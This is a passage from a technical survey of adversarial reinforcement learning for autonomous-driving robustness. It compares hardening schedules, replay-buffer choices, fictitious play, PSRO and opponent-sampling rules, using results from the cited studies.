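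A performance trigger ends the phase when the learner reaches a set standard. Cai and colleagues freeze the adversary once it meets preset convergence criteria, then unfreeze the ego. Their results also show two ways such a trigger can fail.

Their adversary's crash rate fell early in training before rising to a high level. A rule that stopped training as soon as the rate stopped improving would have frozen the adversary near its worst. The crash rate can also level off too low. The VCAT adversary gets a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus raised the share of episodes in which the ego crashed from 22.2% to 83.4% at one junction, from 7.2% to 23.8% at a second, and from 3.5% to 46.0% at a third. A rule that only waits for a steady crash rate could stop training at the weaker adversary.

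Requiring a particular crash rate, such as 80%, avoids that mistake, but an adversary may never reach that rate against a robust ego. It therefore seems best to combine a trigger with a minimum and a maximum number of steps. If an adversary reaches the maximum with few crashes, the cause is worth investigating, because it may be either a robust ego or a poor reward for the adversary.

### One round of hardening or many

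A single round can remove a weakness almost completely and still leave the ego as easy to beat as before. The clearest example is in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which studied a game between simulated humanoid robots in which a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million steps against old versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

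The new blocker won 87% of the games without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time against the same blocker. The weakness was therefore in how the runner responded to what it observed.

Fine-tuning the runner against this blocker reduced the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then froze the improved runner and trained a second blocker from scratch, which won at least as often as the first had before the fine-tuning. The second blocker won differently, by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues take this change as a sign of progress, since confusing the runner from a distance no longer worked. They suggest that repeated fine-tuning might protect against a wider range of attacks.

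Most of the driving studies stop where the runner in the running game looked safe, before the adversary is retrained. In the T-junction experiment, Sharif and Marijan scored collisions from 0 to 1 by the share of each test episode that counted as an error. After one round of training against the off-road adversary, the score for collisions with other cars fell from 0.55 to 0.08 for one ego and from 0.40 to 0.07 for the other. The tests used the same adversary as the training, so these results are comparable to the drop from 87% to 10% in the running game. Sharif and Marijan leave retraining the adversary to future work.

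The result of one round also depends heavily on which adversary the ego trained against. Cai and colleagues hardened one set of egos against an adversary trained with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When tested against their own VCAT adversary, these egos crashed in 91.8%, 18.0% and 28.1% of episodes at the three junctions. Egos hardened against the VCAT adversary crashed in only 3.0%, 10.8% and 6.3% of episodes when tested against an adversary trained with TD3, another standard algorithm. The comparison favours VCAT, but Cai and colleagues did not test the VCAT-hardened egos against a new VCAT adversary.

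Gleave and colleagues also propose a longer process in which new opponents keep joining a pool and each policy trains against a fixed opponent for a long time. The long phases are meant to avoid local equilibria, in which no small change helps either player although a large one would. Pinto and colleagues warn about overfitting to a fixed adversary, but a varied pool makes long phases safer because the ego can also meet older opponents.

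### Old weights or a fresh start

At the start of each phase, a player can continue from its old parameters, which is called a warm start, or begin again from random ones. A warm start is nearly always better for the ego because most of what it has learned, such as keeping its lane and following other cars, is still useful. In the T-junction experiment, retraining the egos took less than half as many steps as their original training.

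Deciding whether to use a warm start is harder for the adversary. A warm start saves time because the adversary can already approach the ego and only needs to adjust its attack, but it may adjust too little. For example, if it has learned to cut in from the left and the ego has learned to brake for this, the adversary may try only slightly earlier or later cut-ins and never learn that the ego handles sudden braking badly. This is especially likely if the adversary's policy has become nearly deterministic.

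Gleave and colleagues make a related argument for starting the adversary from random parameters. Two players that learned together may have settled into a local equilibrium. An adversary with a random start probably begins far from that equilibrium, so it can find attacks that the old opponent would never have reached by small changes. In their experiments, the new blocker trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. In the T-junction experiment the corresponding figure was 19%, so restarting the adversary every cycle would add considerably more training.

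A team could keep training the previous adversary in most cycles and train a new one from scratch every few cycles. If the new adversary finds crashes that the continued one missed, warm-starting has left weaknesses in the driving policy undetected.

### The replay buffer as a hidden opponent pool

Past experience, as well as parameters, can carry over between phases. Many algorithms, including DQN, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), store this experience in a replay buffer. Each entry, or transition, records a state, the learner's action, the reward and the next state. At every update, the algorithm draws a random batch of transitions, some of which may be old. By contrast, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns from recent episodes and then discards them, as does the method that Pinto and colleagues used.

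If the ego's replay buffer is kept when the adversary changes, the ego continues to learn from episodes against earlier adversaries. The buffer then acts as an opponent pool, even if every new episode uses only the newest adversary. Suppose each hardening phase adds 100,000 transitions and the buffer holds a million. At the end of the third phase, two-thirds of the data comes from the first two adversaries. If the buffer holds only 50,000, all of their data is gone by halfway through the third phase.

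Large buffers are common in driving work. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) train an ego for 3,000 episodes of at most 30 steps. Their buffer holds a million transitions and training produces at most 90,000, so the buffer never discards any.

Learning from an old buffer differs from driving against an old adversary because the stored episodes show how an earlier ego drove, and the adversary in them can't respond to the current ego. The buffer may contain hundreds of cut-ins that ended in a crash but none in which the ego braked as it would now. It also mixes several adversaries, so after the same state and action, one may brake and another may speed up. Unless the ego can tell them apart, it learns a value averaged over their behaviour.

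Old data cause more trouble for the adversary. If the first ego never braked for cut-ins, the adversary's buffer is full of cut-ins that earned the collision reward. The hardened ego does brake, but the old records still make cut-ins look effective. It therefore makes sense to clear the adversary's buffer at the start of each falsification phase.

Keeping the buffer may help protect the ego against forgetting, but a team should decide this deliberately and report it. Otherwise, two runs reported as using latest-only sampling may differ in how much the ego learns from earlier opponents.

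### Keeping ordinary traffic in training

Training the ego only against adversaries prepares it for more hostile traffic than it will encounter. It can also make the ego lose skills it already had.

Gleave and colleagues tested mixing in normal opponents during training. They fine-tuned one runner against the adversarial blocker alone and another against either that blocker or a normal one, chosen at random for each game. Both learned to resist the adversarial blocker equally well, but the first runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Mixing prevented most of this forgetting, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games against the second runner, up from 48% before fine-tuning. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that helped against normal opponents but were easy for an adversary to manipulate.

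The share of ordinary traffic can also change during training. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) present SAGE, a scenario generator with an adjustable level of aggression. The share of the ego's episodes that contain an attack rises from 10% at the start to 90% by the middle of training. The attacks also become more aggressive, so that the ego can learn normal driving before it faces the hardest cases. That final share is well above the shares that worked best in *RiskStage*, but the ego in SAGE has already had plenty of ordinary practice by then.

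### CARRL: few attacks and separate buffers

Ordinary and hostile experience can also mix within a single episode. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARRL, which is based on the idea that danger in traffic is concentrated in a few moments. The ego makes a left turn across oncoming traffic and controls only its acceleration. The adversary slightly changes what the ego observes about its own motion and the six nearest vehicles, rather than driving a car itself.

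An episode lasts up to 30 steps, and the adversary may attack in at most five of them. At each step it selects whether to attack and, if so, a target acceleration for the ego. A separate calculation then searches for a small change to the observation that would make the ego choose that acceleration. The adversary earns reward only for collisions, while the ego earns reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. The two players train in alternating phases.

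Because attacks are rare, they would make up only a small part of the ego's training data. CARRL therefore keeps two replay buffers, one for normal steps and one for attacked steps, and draws half of every batch from each. It also adds a consistency constraint that compares the ego's action probabilities with and without the attack and limits their average KL divergence across attacked steps to 0.1. This constraint is meant to keep small changes in the observation from causing large changes in driving.

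Wei and colleagues compared CARRL with six other methods. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard algorithms with no protection against attacks. SAC-Lag and FNI add safety mechanisms, and DARRL trains against an adversary that can attack at every step. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision at three attack strengths. Attack strength is the largest change allowed to any one input. The last column gives the average speed without attacks.

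| Method | No attack | Strength 0.03 | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.07 | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 82.17% | 87.33% | 90.00% | 12.97 |
| SAC | 10.83% | 56.67% | 87.00% | 90.83% | 12.81 |
| TD3 | 12.67% | 57.67% | 82.50% | 89.50% | 12.76 |
| SAC-Lag | 3.67% | 31.83% | 50.50% | 61.33% | 12.68 |
| FNI | 0% | 56.33% | 76.67% | 87.33% | 12.62 |
| DARRL | 18.33% | 51.83% | 57.83% | 65.17% | 12.73 |
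| CARRL | 0% | 3.67% | 4.40% | 38.67% | 10.98 |

The collision rate of 3.67% is far below every baseline's, but it is for the weakest attacks in the table, and it rises about tenfold at a strength of 0.07. The attacks also came from the same kind of adversary that CARRL trained against, whereas five of the six baselines trained without any adversary. DARRL is the fairest comparison, but its results vary between studies. In a very similar left-turn test by Fan and colleagues, DARRL collided in only 1.5% of episodes without attacks, compared with 18.33% here.

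Wei and colleagues also isolated the effect of sparse attacks by training a version of CARRL whose adversary could attack at every step. This ego did worse than CARRL both without attacks and against sparse attacks. They attribute this mainly to a lack of normal experience during training, which agrees with what Gleave and colleagues found in the running game.

Fan and colleagues' method, IGCARL, lets the adversary attack at every step and instead protects normal driving by adding two constraints to the ego's training. One is a consistency constraint like CARRL's. The other penalises the ego if, given correct observations, it chooses actions that the adversary estimates will lead to collisions. The trained ego completed every attack-free test and drove only about 4% slower than one trained with PPO. Under attack, it collided in 25.5% of episodes at a strength of 0.03 and 12.8% at 0.05, compared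 with 42.8% and 31.8% for DARRL.

The stronger attack caused fewer collisions, which is odd. An adversary with a limit of 0.05 can use every attack available at 0.03, so if fully trained it should do at least as well against the same ego. Either the egos differed or the stronger adversary hadn't learned to use the larger limit.

Separate buffers also work for an adversary that drives another car, since the team can still store ordinary and hostile episodes apart. The consistency constraint doesn't suit this adversary, because the ego has to drive differently when another car really cuts in. It suits attacks that falsify the ego's observations, where the road itself hasn't changed and the ego should drive as it would have without the attack.

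### How failed hardening shows

Over-cautious driving is the easiest failure to miss because it lowers the crash rate. Nie and colleagues trained egos on 300 recorded scenes with different kinds of attack and tested them on 70 others. The table shows the results in ordinary recorded traffic. Its last column is the collision rate divided by the share of the route completed, a rough estimate of collisions per full route.

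| Training traffic | Collision rate | Route completed | Speed (m/s) | Collisions per full route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 23% | 72% | 9.0 | 0.32 |
| *CAT* attacks | 18% | 67% | 7.2 | 0.27 |
| Rule-based attacks | 13% | 63% | 6.0 | 0.21 |
| SAGE attacks | 16% | 77% | 9.3 | 0.21 |

The ego trained on rule-based attacks had the lowest collision rate, but it drove a third slower than the ego without adversarial training and completed less of its route. Per full route, it collided about as often as the SAGE ego, which drove much faster. The rule-based result matches what Zhang and colleagues found, but here the *CAT* ego also drove slower and completed less of its route than the ego trained only on recorded traffic.

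Nie and colleagues credit the gradual increase in attacks for SAGE's good results in normal traffic. Their ablations change the generator's design but not this schedule, so the generator may be responsible instead. The gap between 16% and 18% is also only one or two collisions in 70 test scenes.

CARRL shows some of the same caution. Its ego drove 15% slower than the PPO ego when nobody was attacking. When the adversary could attack at every step, CARRL had fewer collisions than the version trained on constant attacks, but it completed slightly fewer turns. More of its episodes must therefore have ended without a collision but with the ego still short of its target lane, so a team should report unfinished episodes separately from collisions.

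The hardening phase can also fail to lower the crash rate. In the T-junction experiment, retraining against the collision-seeking adversary raised the score for collisions with other cars from 0.19 to 0.26 for one ego and from 0.10 to 0.39 for the other. Sharif and Marijan explain that the adversary rammed the egos on purpose and that they usually couldn't recover. The egos did learn something, as their first collision came later and they drove off the road less. But the adversary gave them too few chances to learn how to avoid a crash.

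The replay test with a competent driver helps find the cause. If that driver also crashes, the adversary needs tighter limits. If the driver avoids most of the crashes, the ego probably needs more training or an easier adversary to start with.

The crash rate should fall within a hardening phase, but it needn't fall from one cycle to the next. Each new adversary has trained against the improved ego, so it may cause as many crashes as the last one did, even though the ego now survives attacks that used to beat it, as happened in the running game. The team can check for improvement across cycles by testing each new ego against the same stored adversaries.

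A loss of performance in normal traffic goes unnoticed unless someone measures it. The VCAT experiments included tests in which the other car started from a random position without any learned attack. The egos crashed in 1.2%, 1.0% and 1.9% of these episodes at the three junctions before hardening, and in 2.0%, 0.9% and 2.7% afterwards. Cai and colleagues present the post-hardening rates as evidence of robustness, but the comparison shows no improvement in ordinary encounters and perhaps a slight decline. Running a fixed set of ordinary scenes after every hardening phase would reveal such a decline early enough to return to a stored ego.

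An ego can also become too specialised in one kind of attack. Nie and colleagues tested their egos on attacks from other generators. The ego trained on rule-based attacks collided in 29% of scenes with rule-based attacks and 35% of scenes with *CAT* attacks. The ego trained with *CAT* collided in 30% of *CAT* scenes and 39% of rule-based ones. Each ego did best against the generator it had trained with, so a team that tests only on its own attacks will tend to overestimate how much the ego has improved.

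## Why training against the newest opponent can go in circles

If the ego gets worse against older opponents, the adversary can go back to an older attack. Later cycles then repeat earlier ones, and the ego makes no lasting progress.

Training can go in circles for two possible reasons. In strategic cycling, no single response works against every opponent, so whatever the ego learns leaves it open to some attack. In forgetting, one policy could handle every opponent, but the ego loses old skills because it no longer trains against the old opponents. Both can produce the same crash rates, but they need different remedies.

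Training only against the newest adversary is safest when the game is transitive, meaning that an ego that can beat the newest adversary can also beat all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this method assumes transitivity, and that the assumption fails in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. One adversary cuts in ahead of the ego and another tailgates it. The ego can brake or accelerate, and the table gives its crash rate.

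| Ego's response | Adversary cuts in | Adversary tailgates |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10% | 90% |
| Accelerate | 90% | 10% |

Suppose the ego starts by braking. In the falsification phase, the adversary learns to tailgate, and the crash rate rises to 90%. In the hardening phase, the ego learns to accelerate, and the rate falls to 10%. The next adversary learns to cut in, raising the rate to 90% again, and the ego returns to braking, which lowers it to 10%. After two cycles, both players are back where they began, and latest-only sampling repeats the loop forever. A team that recorded the crash rate only at the end of each hardening phase would see a steady 10%.

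Whether the ego can do better depends on what information it has when it acts. Suppose it must choose before it can identify the adversary, and it brakes with probability *p*. Its crash rate is then 0.9 − 0.8*p* against the cut-in and 0.1 + 0.8*p* against the tailgater. The higher of these two rates is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where both are 50%. The ego can't guarantee a lower crash rate than this, and it must choose at random to achieve it.

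If the ego can tell which adversary it faces, it can brake for the cut-in and accelerate away from the tailgater, and crash 10% of the time against either. A single deterministic policy can do this, because it can choose different actions in different states. On the two-lane road, one car is ahead and the other behind, so the ego can usually tell them apart. Strategic cycling is more likely when the ego has to act before it can tell, for example when a car alongside might either pull in front or drop behind.

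### Telling forgetting from cycling

Forgetting can cause the same swing between 10% and 90% even when the ego observes everything it needs. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations. While the ego trains only against the tailgater, updates that make it accelerate can also change how it responds when a car cuts in, and because these episodes contain no cut-ins, the mistake goes uncorrected.

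Qin, Pang and Yu (2019), in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, looked for this effect in Mini-RTS, a small real-time strategy game. During training, they tested their policies against two fixed scripted opponents. The win rates of ordinary networks dropped notably at some points, even when the networks trained against a pool of past opponents. Win rates hardly dropped for a policy they built that adds a new sub-network for each new opponent, freezes the old ones and uses a selector network to choose among the sub-networks in every state.

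A drop against a fixed opponent could come from cycling as well as forgetting, since an ego that alternates between braking and accelerating also does better and worse against a fixed cut-in. The expanding policy's stability is stronger evidence of forgetting, because it suggests that one policy could keep the old skills while learning new ones.

Researchers don't always separate the two causes. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports "cyclic catastrophic forgetting" in a version of rock, paper, scissors, although cycles in that game are at least partly strategic. The effect appeared when the learner trained only against its latest self and was weaker under uniform sampling.

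One way to check whether the ego is forgetting or can't tell the conflicting adversaries apart is to train a copy of it against an equal mixture of both. In the constructed example, if the ego can tell them apart, it should reach about 10% against both, which would show that the earlier failure was forgetting. If it can't, it will average 50% however long it trains, and giving it more information, such as the speed of the car behind, may help more than further training. A result in between is harder to interpret, because the network may be too small or may need more episodes.

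### Why one adversary may not be enough

In game theory, a pure strategy fixes the player's action in every situation. A player with a mixed strategy picks one pure strategy at random before the episode and keeps to it throughout.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, argue that much robust reinforcement learning looks for a solution in single policies when there may not be one. The general problem is to choose a distribution *p* over ego policies and a distribution *q* over adversaries:

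$$\max_{p}\;\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\;\psi\sim q}\left[h(\theta,\psi)\right]$$

Here *h* is the ego's return. Most methods replace this with the simpler problem of finding one θ and one ψ. In the constructed example, if each player must use a pure strategy, the crash rate is 90% when the ego chooses first and 10% when the adversary does. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because one player can always gain by switching. With mixed strategies, the crash rate is 50% whichever player chooses first.

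Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary creates wind from the north or south. If the wind in each state always comes from the same side, the robot learns to push back against it and may lose its balance when the wind stops.

Adding randomness to the adversary in the usual way, by drawing each action from a Gaussian distribution, doesn't help much. Policies for continuous control often do this, but a Gaussian is centred on one value. If the spread is small, the robot can still predict the wind and counteract it. If the spread is large, gusts from the two sides cancel out on average. Either way, the robot doesn't learn to expect a strong, steady wind from an unknown side. To teach it that, the adversary would have to pick a side before the episode and keep to it, which is difficult for a policy that reacts only to the current state and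 doesn't remember its choice.

The robot itself may not need a mixed strategy, since one careful gait might cope with wind from either side. Training against only the newest adversary would miss such a solution, as the driving example can show. Suppose the ego can also change lanes, which leads to a crash 30% of the time against either adversary. Changing lanes is then the best policy overall, because its worst-case crash rate is 30%. But braking does better against the cut-in and accelerating does better against the tailgater, so an ego that trains against one adversary at a time never learns to change lanes. Against an equal mixture of the two, braking and accelerating each lead to a crash 50% of the time, so changing lanes becomes the best response.

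Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train one policy against several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. This did better than training against a single adversary in their robotics experiments, but they say they have no compelling theory of why. The adversaries may together approximate a mixed strategy, or a larger group may be more likely to contain a strong adversary.

In some games, a player doesn't need to randomize. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) compares two ways of disturbing a robot's actions. If the adversary takes over with a fixed probability at each step, a deterministic policy is always enough, because only one player's action takes effect at a time. If the adversary's action is blended with the robot's own, the best policy may have to be random. Two cars on a road are closer to the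 second case, since both act at every step and the right action for one depends on what the other does.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, replaces the newest opponent with the opponent's whole history. In each round, a player finds the best response to the average of everything the other player has done so far, then adds that response to its own average:

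$$\bar{\pi}_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar{\pi}_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,\mathrm{BR}(\bar{\sigma}_k)$$

Here π̄ₖ is the ego's average strategy after *k* rounds, σ̄ₖ is the adversary's, and BR is the best response.

In the original two-response example, suppose the players choose at the same time, the ego starts by braking and the opponent by cutting in, and each repeats its last choice when two options are equally good. The ego brakes for 3 rounds, accelerates for 10, brakes for 18 and accelerates for 26. By the end of each run, it has braked in 100%, 23%, 68% and 37% of all rounds so far. This share is approaching 50%, which gives the best guarantee.

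The newest ego, however, either always brakes or always accelerates, so the right adversary can still make it crash 90% of the time. Only the average of the past egos comes close to the 50% guarantee. To use this average, a team would have to keep the old egos and draw one at random for each episode, or train another policy to imitate the mixture.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) lists other games with this property, including those in which the players share the same interests and most games in which one player has only two actions. But Lloyd Shapley found a three-action variant of rock, paper, scissors, with rewards that don't sum to zero, in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium, as *Complexity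 Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts. Driving rewards often don't sum to zero either, so Robinson's theorem may not apply.

Even in zero-sum games, convergence can be very slow. It is usually measured by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses against each other's averages. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after *t* rounds the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t*. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a ten-action game in which the gap shrinks only as *t*^(−1/3), even though no ties between best responses occur after the first round. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved that the rate can be as slow as *t*^(−1/*k*) for any whole number *k* from 2 upwards. Halving the gap takes about 4 times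 as many rounds at Karlin's rate, and about 256 times as many in the 2026 paper's game with 76 actions per player. These are worst cases, but a guarantee of convergence in the long run is still little help in predicting the result of ten cycles of training a driving policy.

Moon also proves that in some zero-sum games the averages never settle on one strategy. This can happen when a range of mixed strategies gives the same guarantee and the average keeps moving around that range. The guarantee doesn't get worse, but a team that waits for the strategy to stop changing may never see that happen.

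### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past response equal weight, however weak it was. The double oracle algorithm, which *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) credits to McMahan and colleagues, chooses the weights by solving a smaller game:

1. Each player starts with a small set of strategies.
2. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to these sets.
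3. Each player adds its best response, out of all possible strategies, to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
4. The process repeats until neither player can find a better response.

In the example with lane changes, the ego starts with only braking and the adversary with only cutting in. The adversary adds tailgating, and the ego then adds accelerating. At the equilibrium of this smaller game, each player uses its two options equally often, and the crash rate is 50%. The ego's best response to that mixture is to change lanes, so it adds that option. The new equilibrium has a crash rate of 30%, and the algorithm stops because neither player can improve on it.

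Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, but it may have to list every strategy first, as it does in rock, paper, scissors. Listing every strategy is impossible when the strategies are neural networks.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to such policies in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to a weighted mixture of stored opponents. It then simulates games between all the stored policies and records the results in a table, which a separate algorithm uses to set the next weights.

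PSRO includes several simpler methods as special cases. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives iterated best response, or latest-only sampling. Equal weights give fictitious play, or uniform sampling, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues warn that equilibrium weights can leave a policy unprepared for opponents outside the equilibrium, so they give every stored policy at least a small probability.

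Filling the table can take a lot of computation. Ten egos and ten adversaries give 100 entries, so running 10,000 episodes per entry takes a million episodes. Qin and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per entry in a small grid game and suspected that the estimates were still too rough. In Mini-RTS, filling the table took so long that they didn't complete the PSRO runs.

### Where deep reinforcement learning departs from the theory

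Fictitious play and double oracle assume that each player finds an exact best response. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate one, and may stop at a policy that small changes can't improve. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) uses a version of fictitious play that allows approximate responses, but its convergence result requires the errors in those responses to shrink to zero over time. A team that gives every phase the same number of training steps has no reason to expect its errors to do so.

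A single network may also be unable to represent the average strategy. If a policy with a Gaussian distribution over acceleration learns to imitate an equal mixture of hard braking and hard acceleration, it may centre on keeping its speed instead of doing either. Karthikeyan and Pant argue that policies centred on one action tend to overfit to recent opponents and neglect earlier ones. They instead use diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing random noise and can represent several distinct choices.

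An opponent pool avoids part of this problem because it stores old adversaries separately, so one network doesn't have to represent them all. The ego still has to learn a single policy that copes with all of them, and it can forget how to handle those it trains against too rarely.

### When alternating training becomes unstable

Alternating training can also fail in a system too simple for forgetting. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the method of Pinto and colleagues in linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the costs are quadratic. One of their examples has a single number *x* as its state:

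$$x_{t+1}=2.7\,x_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t$$

The ego chooses *u* = −*Kx* and the adversary chooses *w* = −*Lx*, so each has only one parameter to learn. Every step multiplies *x* by 2.7 + 0.45*K* + 0.15*L*. The system is stable, meaning *x* dies away, exactly when this factor lies between −1 and 1. The ego minimises the total of *x*² + *u*² − 2.0736*w*², and the adversary maximises it. The last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances.

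In the first experiment, the ego starts at *K* = −4.6. Without an adversary, the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. When the adversary trains against this frozen ego, *L* keeps rising, and the system becomes unstable once *L* passes about 2.47. The adversary can raise the cost without limit, so it has no best response to converge to.

In the second experiment the ego starts at *K* = −6.6, where it can withstand the worst disturbance. The adversary converges to *L* = −2.56, and the factor is a stable −0.65. When the ego then trains against this frozen adversary, *K* rises until the system becomes unstable, at about −2.92. This happens because the cost function penalises the adversary's disturbance by about 13.6*x*² per step, which counts in the ego's favour. Once the ego's own costs fall below that amount, it gains by letting *x* grow, so it learns to exploit the frozen adversary instead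 of controlling the system.

Both failures occur with exact gradients, so noisy data can't be the cause. The game also has a stable equilibrium, at *K* ≈ −5.50 and *L* ≈ 0.88, which these runs never reach.

Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that a different schedule does reach it. The ego must start from a policy that can withstand the worst disturbance. In each round, the adversary starts from a stable point, such as zero disturbance, and trains to convergence, and then the ego makes one small update. The system stays stable throughout. In simulations, updating each player once in turn also worked from a robust starting policy, but some schedules between these two failed even when the starting policy was robust.

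The proof doesn't cover neural networks or traffic, and a full falsification phase for every ego update would take far too much computation in driving. The second failure depends on a reward that credits the ego for the adversary's effort, which most driving rewards don't do. The first failure is more relevant to driving, since an adversary can overwhelm an ego that drives well in ordinary traffic. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) likewise warn in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that, when a system is hard to stabilise, a strong adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller and can leave the final policy less robust. An opponent pool doesn't solve this problem if its members are already too strong for the ego to learn from.

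## Rules for choosing opponents from a pool

A team that stores old adversaries needs a rule for choosing which one the ego faces in each episode. Some rules depend only on an adversary's age, and others on how often it wins.

In *CRASH*, the adversary also needs a rule for choosing opponents, because both players draw from pools. Under uniform and prioritised sampling, the ego trains against stored adversaries and the adversary against stored egos. Both players use the same formulas, with the roles exchanged.

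### Rules based on age

If the pool holds *n* adversaries, numbered from oldest to newest, latest-only sampling always picks adversary *n*. The ego trains only against the attack it has practised least, but it may forget how to handle older ones or cycle through the same strategies. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, also found that one player could become so much stronger early in training that the other never recovered.

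Uniform sampling gives each adversary a probability of 1/*n*. This is even within a cycle but not over a whole run, because older adversaries have been in the pool for longer. After *C* cycles of equal length, the time that the ego has spent on adversary *j*, measured in cycles, is

$$\sum_{c=j}^{C}\frac{1}{c}$$

Over five cycles, the ego spends 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 cycles' worth of training against the first adversary and 0.2 against the fifth. That is 46% of its training against the oldest adversary and 4% against the newest, although only the newest has trained against the latest ego.

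The ego may learn little from much of its training against old adversaries. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that uniform sampling wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time. Their system, AlphaStar, learned the strategy game StarCraft II by playing against a large pool of versions of itself. A team can compensate by lengthening each hardening phase as the pool grows, but the fifth phase would have to be five times as long as the first to give every new adversary one full cycle's worth of training.

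A recency window drops the oldest opponents. Bansal and colleagues draw the opponent's version number from Uniform(δ*v*, *v*), where *v* is the newest version and δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0 the window covers the whole history, and with δ = 1 it contains only the newest version. With δ = 0.5 and ten versions, the learner meets versions 5 to 10. This window widens as training goes on. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) instead used a fixed window for the video game Pong, keeping the last five versions and adding a new one every 250,000 steps. The drawback of any window is that the learner stops practising against opponents that have dropped out of it.

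A fixed split reserves most episodes for the newest opponent and divides the rest among the older ones. *ColosseumRL* (2019) combines this split with a window of recent versions. The learner meets the newest version 80% of the time and otherwise one of the 3 or 15 versions before it.

The table shows how many cycles' worth of training the ego spends on each adversary over five equal cycles. The ego spends 80% of its training on whichever adversary is newest and divides the other 20% equally among all the older ones.

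| Rule | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 | Adversary 4 | Adversary 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 2.28 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Window, δ = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 80/20 split | 1.42 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Latest-only sampling divides total practice most evenly among the adversaries, but forgetting depends on when the practice takes place. By the fifth cycle, the ego has not faced the first adversary for four cycles under this rule. In that cycle, the first adversary appears in 20% of episodes under uniform sampling, 5% under the split and none under the window. The split therefore takes little time and keeps every old attack in training, though 5% may not be enough to prevent forgetting.

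### Priority by rating

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that sampling opponents uniformly prepares a player for the average skill in the pool, and that the player should meet stronger opponents more often. They measure strength with Elo ratings, a system developed for chess that gives each player a single number.

Every new player starts at 1000. When the ego has rating R_ego and adversary *i* has rating R_i, the adversary's expected score is

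$$E_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\dfrac{R_{\text{ego}}-R_i}{\zeta}\right)}$$

This is the predicted probability of a crash, since the adversary wins an episode if the cars collide and the ego wins if they don't. The scale ζ sets how much a given gap in ratings matters. After each episode, the adversary's rating changes by *K* times the surprise:

$$R_i' = R_i + K\,(S-E_i)$$

Here *S* is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, and *K* sets the size of the rating updates. An adversary with an expected score of 0.9 gains 0.1*K* from a crash but loses 0.9*K* if the ego avoids one. The ego's rating follows the same rule with the outcomes reversed.

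The probability of choosing adversary *i* is then

$$P(i)=\frac{E_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j E_j^{\,\beta}}$$

where a larger β favours strong adversaries more. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report their values of ζ, *K* or β, so the table assumes the usual chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means winning ten games out of eleven. The ego has a rating of 1000, and the adversaries' ratings come from an illustration in *CRASH*.

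| Adversary's rating | Expected score | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.24 | 12% | 4% |
| 1300 | 0.85 | 43% | 46% |
| 1375 | 0.90 | 45% | 51% |

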